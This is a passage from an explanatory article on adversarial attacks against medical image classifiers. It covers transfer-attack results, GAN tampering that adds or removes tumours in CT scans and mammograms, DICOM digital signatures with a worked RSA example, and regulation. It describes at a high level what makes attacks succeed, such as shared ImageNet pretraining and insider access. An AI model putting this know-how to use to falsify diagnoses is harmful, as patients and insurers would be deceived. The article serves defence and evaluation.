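| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
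| Different architecture, half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Earlier studies of transfer attacks on medical networks trained the attacker's network and the target on the same images, which is the most favourable case for the attacker. The attack was considerably weaker when the attacker's network was trained on other images from the same source or had a different architecture from the target. Even an attacker with neither the target's training images nor its architecture reduced performance on retinal images from 0.86 to 0.66, which would make a screening program useless.

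The averages probably understate the danger, because a real attacker could choose the more effective method. In a preliminary test on retinal images, FGSM reduced the AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56. Bortsova's team also computed each perturbation on a single substitute model, whereas Levy's team averaged over several when they broke the embedded denoiser.

An attacker who guesses the target's architecture wrong can still succeed if the target and substitute networks were both pretrained on ImageNet. In a test on retinal networks, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.24 when both were pretrained but had different architectures. It fell only to 0.80 when they shared an architecture but only the target was pretrained.

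Pretraining mattered just as much for the targets trained on only about 4,000 retinal images. When the target and the attacker's model were both pretrained and had the same architecture, the attacks reduced the AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pretraining, the attacks had hardly any effect, but those networks had an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack, so there is little reason to attack them. The tissue results are more encouraging. A target trained on about 15,000 tissue images without pretraining had an AUC of 0.81 and kept 0.78 under attack, so here the developer would lose nothing by starting from random parameters.

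Bortsova's team advise developers to keep the architecture and training data private, and to consider custom architectures and random starting parameters. They recommend this only in addition to explicit defences, and they want the methods used to evaluate a system to stay public. The advice makes sense as a way to slow attackers, but it conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, since the protection disappears once someone buys or leaks the model. Starting from random parameters instead of pretrained ones can also reduce performance. In networks trained on about 39,000 retinal images, it lowered the AUC on clean images from 0.94 to 0.86, and that loss would affect every patient.

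Curl, Ampomah and colleagues report much higher success rates in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026). They tested seven networks on four collections of medical images, with seven attacks and five budgets, for a total of 3,500 combinations. Attacks transferred between convolutional networks 72% to 82% of the time, and between vision transformers 91% to 93% of the time. The researchers warn that an attacker with access to one transformer could reliably fool others.

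The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. The team used networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and did not train them on the medical tasks. It also seems to have counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success, even if the network had already been wrong before it. A network that guesses at random among the nine tissue classes in one of the collections is wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

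This would explain why the size of the perturbation made almost no difference. Across budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl and colleagues take this to mean that the success of adversarial attacks is generally unrelated to the size of the change. In Bortsova's tests, however, where the networks had learned the task, tripling the FGSM budget on tissue images from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.45.

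The most successful transfer attack in the 2026 study had a success rate of 92.3% and combined the gradients of all the networks in a family. The target was apparently one of those networks, in which case this was not a transfer attack. The team also did not test whether attacks transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer. Bortsova's experiments are older and use simpler attacks, but they are much better evidence about attackers with limited knowledge.

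### Invisible noise or a visible fake

Someone who can alter a scan could add a tumour to it instead of adversarial noise. Bortsova's team consider noise more likely, because a small perturbation is certain to look realistic, while programs that change an image's content are hard to control and may need large training sets.

Mirsky's experiment weakens that argument. The team used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make convincing fake images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. One GAN added lung nodules to CT scans and another removed them. Both changed only a small block of the scan. The training data came from a public collection of 888 scans, and only 169 nodules in it were the right size for the GAN that added them.

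Three radiologists diagnosed a mixture of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They found cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and declared 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. After learning about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. Removal was probably harder to spot because it leaves nothing suspicious to examine. A leading lung cancer screening network misdiagnosed every altered scan.

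Adversarial training would not have helped that network, because a classifier that reports cancer when a scan contains a convincing fake tumour is working as intended. Only a check on whether the scan has been altered could reveal the fraud.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did a similar experiment with mammograms from 1,284 women. They used GANs to add or remove cancerous tissue, which changed a diagnostic network's output in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. The network classified 42 of 44 cancer images as negative after the GANs had removed the cancerous tissue, but only 209 of 319 healthy images as positive after the GANs had added it.

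Five breast radiologists judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. They then studied 100 real images side by side with their altered versions and took a second test with new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted, first test | Real images recognised, first test | Fakes spotted, second test | Real images recognised, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
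| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The share of fakes spotted is hard to interpret without the share of real images wrongly called fake. In the second test, the least experienced reader called 27% of the fakes fake, but also about 35% of the real images, which is worse than guessing. Of the other four readers, only the one with 12 years of experience clearly improved, although Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training helped all four with little or no downside. The reader with 13 years of experience spotted more fakes but called about half of the real images fake.

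Even the best reader would be a poor safeguard in practice, because fakes would be rare. If 10 of 10,000 mammograms were fake and a hospital matched the first-test results of the reader with seven years of experience, it would catch about seven fakes and investigate about 600 genuine mammograms.

The readers in this study knew that some images might be fake and did not have to make a diagnosis, so the results don't show how often they would have treated the wrong patient. The team had also reduced the resolution of the images. Two of the readers judged even smaller versions, and in the first test one spotted more of the fakes at the smaller size and the other spotted fewer.

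Neither of these studies tested adversarial noise. Zhou's team argue that noise may be easier for an expert to catch, because the model's diagnosis no longer matches what the image shows. This is true if a radiologist reads the image independently, but not if the radiologist defers to the model or nobody looks at the image, as might happen when an insurer checks claims automatically. Noise is therefore most useful against a model that decides alone, while a fake tumour would usually work better where a doctor also reads the scan.

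It is also unclear how often radiologists would notice the noise itself. Bortsova's team inspected their own perturbed images by eye and found the noise subtle but visible on X-rays, and almost invisible on retinal and tissue images. They recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature can reveal that an image has been changed, whether by adding noise or a fake tumour. The DICOM standard has included signatures since 2001. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) specifies how to create one with RSA, a common method of public-key cryptography. A scanner signs an image as follows.

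1. The scanner runs the pixel data and some of the header through a hash function, which turns them into a short code. With the hash function SHA-256, the code always has 256 bits, and changing a single pixel by one grey level produces a completely different code.
2. The scanner transforms the code with a private key that no other device has. The result is the signature.
3. The scanner stores the signature in the image file, together with a certificate that identifies the owner of the key and contains the matching public key. It can also add a timestamp from a trusted third party.
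4. Before analysing the image, the receiving system computes the hash again, applies the public key to the signature and compares the two codes. It also checks that the hospital trusts whoever issued the certificate. Without this check, an attacker could sign an altered image with a different key.

If m is the hash, s the signature, d the private key, e the public key and N a number that everyone knows, RSA uses

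$$s = m^d \bmod N, \qquad\qquad m = s^e \bmod N$$

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Take N = 33, d = 7 and e = 3. If the hash of an X-ray is 4, the signature is the remainder of 4⁷ = 16,384 divided by 33, which is 16. The receiver computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker has altered the X-ray and its hash is now 9, the codes differ and the receiver rejects the image.

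To sign the altered X-ray, the attacker would need the private key. In this example N is 33, so anyone can work out the key by factoring N into 3 × 11. In practice N has more than 600 digits, and factoring it is infeasible.

An advantage of signatures over defences inside the model is that an adaptive attacker can know the hash function, the public key and every parameter of the diagnostic network, and still cannot alter a signed image without detection. Even the smallest change breaks the signature, so the attacker has no perturbation budget.

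However, the 2026 standard still permits two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, though it notes that MD5's inventors advise against using it. Researchers can construct pairs of different files that share an MD5 or SHA-1 code, so someone who prepares an image before the scanner signs it might be able to swap it for another afterwards. Hospitals can avoid this by accepting only the newer SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256.

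DICOM has two main kinds of signature for images. The device that creates an image can add a creator signature. According to DICOM's 2024 profiles, this lets anyone verify that the pixels have not changed since the image was created. Devices that support creator signatures don't have to add them. A technician or doctor who approves an image can request an authorisation signature, which DICOM describes as a way to verify that the pixels are the ones that person saw.

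### What a signature does not stop

A signature only shows that the image has not changed since it was signed. An attacker who controls the scanner or its workstation can alter the image before the system signs it, and every later signature check will succeed. A photograph of a mole with an adversarial sticker next to it would also pass, because the sticker was already there when the camera took and signed the photograph.

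Old scanners that cannot sign images create a similar gap. Eichelberg's team describe a proposal by Kroll and colleagues to place a small computer behind such a scanner to sign each image before it goes to the archive. This protects the image between the computer and the archive, but an image altered before it reaches the computer still receives a valid signature.

Attackers can also delete the signature, which works if the receiving system accepts unsigned images. Most hospitals have to accept them because their archives and older machines contain many. DICOM's 2022 profiles call for systems that claim to support signatures to check them "wherever possible", but this doesn't help when the signature has been removed. A hospital could start by requiring signatures from the scanners that support them and flagging any unsigned image labelled as coming from one of those scanners.

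Diagnostic software usually resizes an image before classifying it, which would invalidate the signature, so the signature has to be checked before resizing. An attacker who controls the computer that runs the model could still alter the image after the check.

Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, because certificates run out and old algorithms become easier to break. Yet a hospital may need to compare a new scan with one from ten years ago. Signing the whole archive again is impractical, according to Eichelberg and colleagues, but a trusted timestamp can show that a signature existed while it was still valid. The timestamp eventually expires too, so a new one must be added.

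Some researchers prefer digital watermarks, which hide a code in the pixels themselves. A watermark is harder to delete than a signature, but it lowers image quality, and there is no standard for it. It could also interfere with diagnostic networks. If only some of the training images have a watermark, a network may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

### Adoption, guidelines and regulation

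Few hospitals appear to use DICOM signatures, although nobody seems to have published figures. Levy's team found that some scanners can create them, while Eichelberg's team wrote in 2020 that very few support either signatures or encryption. Hospitals have little reason to ask for signatures that their other devices cannot use, so manufacturers have little reason to offer them. There was also no accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically across a PACS, where devices from many manufacturers must accept one another's certificates.

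*Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* included malicious alteration of images among its attack scenarios and found that many of the countermeasures were not in common use. Benoît Desjardins, a radiologist who specialises in cybersecurity, told Diagnostic Imaging that manufacturers had not implemented most of DICOM's security features. He wants them to add creator signatures to images and to warn the recipient when a signature is missing or invalid.

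Desjardins and Chen co-wrote the current American guidelines on radiology security, which SIIM and the American College of Radiology (ACR) published in 2025. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that they are meant to replace a document from 2019. According to Keen, the guidelines recommend several layers of protection, including locked rooms, prompt software updates, access controls and regular staff training, and advise hospitals to assume that an attack is already under way. Keen's account doesn't mention testing diagnostic models against adversarial images. In 2026, the ACR also approved separate recommendations for imaging AI, which, according to The ICE Community, outline steps that imaging facilities can follow.

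In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed inputs designed to deceive a model among the security risks of AI-enabled medical devices. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Neither text sets a perturbation budget or prescribes an adaptive attack, so a manufacturer could presumably still rely on static tests like those that most of the broken defences had passed.

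### Is a secure network enough?

Levy and colleagues prefer network security and signatures to model defences because a hospital creates, stores and analyses its own images, so it can protect them all the way from the scanner to the model. In areas such as face recognition or malware detection, the attacker usually controls the input from the start. The team's priorities are sensible given how easily they broke five model defences.

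But the argument depends on the system being closed. Eichelberg's team criticise the common assumption that a hospital's internal network is secure, though they say it may have been reasonable 20 years ago. They recommend overlapping safeguards, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. For example, a hospital should digitally sign its images and also require each device that sends them to prove its identity.

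Cloud services make the system less closed. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk*, Hardner (2026) reports a warning in the ACR and SIIM guidelines that outside suppliers of cloud and AI services may become a single point of failure. If a supplier's computer checks the signature and then runs the model, the hospital's network security cannot protect the image between those two steps.

Insiders are an even bigger problem for Levy's argument. Bortsova's team suggest that developers ask whether a system's users might want to manipulate its output, and whether they could alter its input without detection. A dishonest clinic that sends images to an insurer meets both conditions. Better security against outsiders would not stop the clinic, because it has legitimate access to its own scanner and network. Digitally signing the images might, if the scanner's manufacturer protects the private key from the clinic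 and the insurer refuses unsigned images.

Many images also come from outside the hospital. Patients bring scans on discs from other clinics, and some send phone photographs of their skin. Checking a disc for malware does not reveal adversarial noise. A digital signature from the other clinic would help only if the hospital trusted that clinic's certificate, and an ordinary phone photograph has no DICOM signature.

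For these images, the model's own robustness may be the only technical obstacle. Bortsova's team accept that every known defence is only partly effective, but still recommend using the best ones because they make an attack harder. Adversarial training, the most plausible candidate, could force the attacker to make larger and more visible changes, though this protects the patient only if someone looks at the image.
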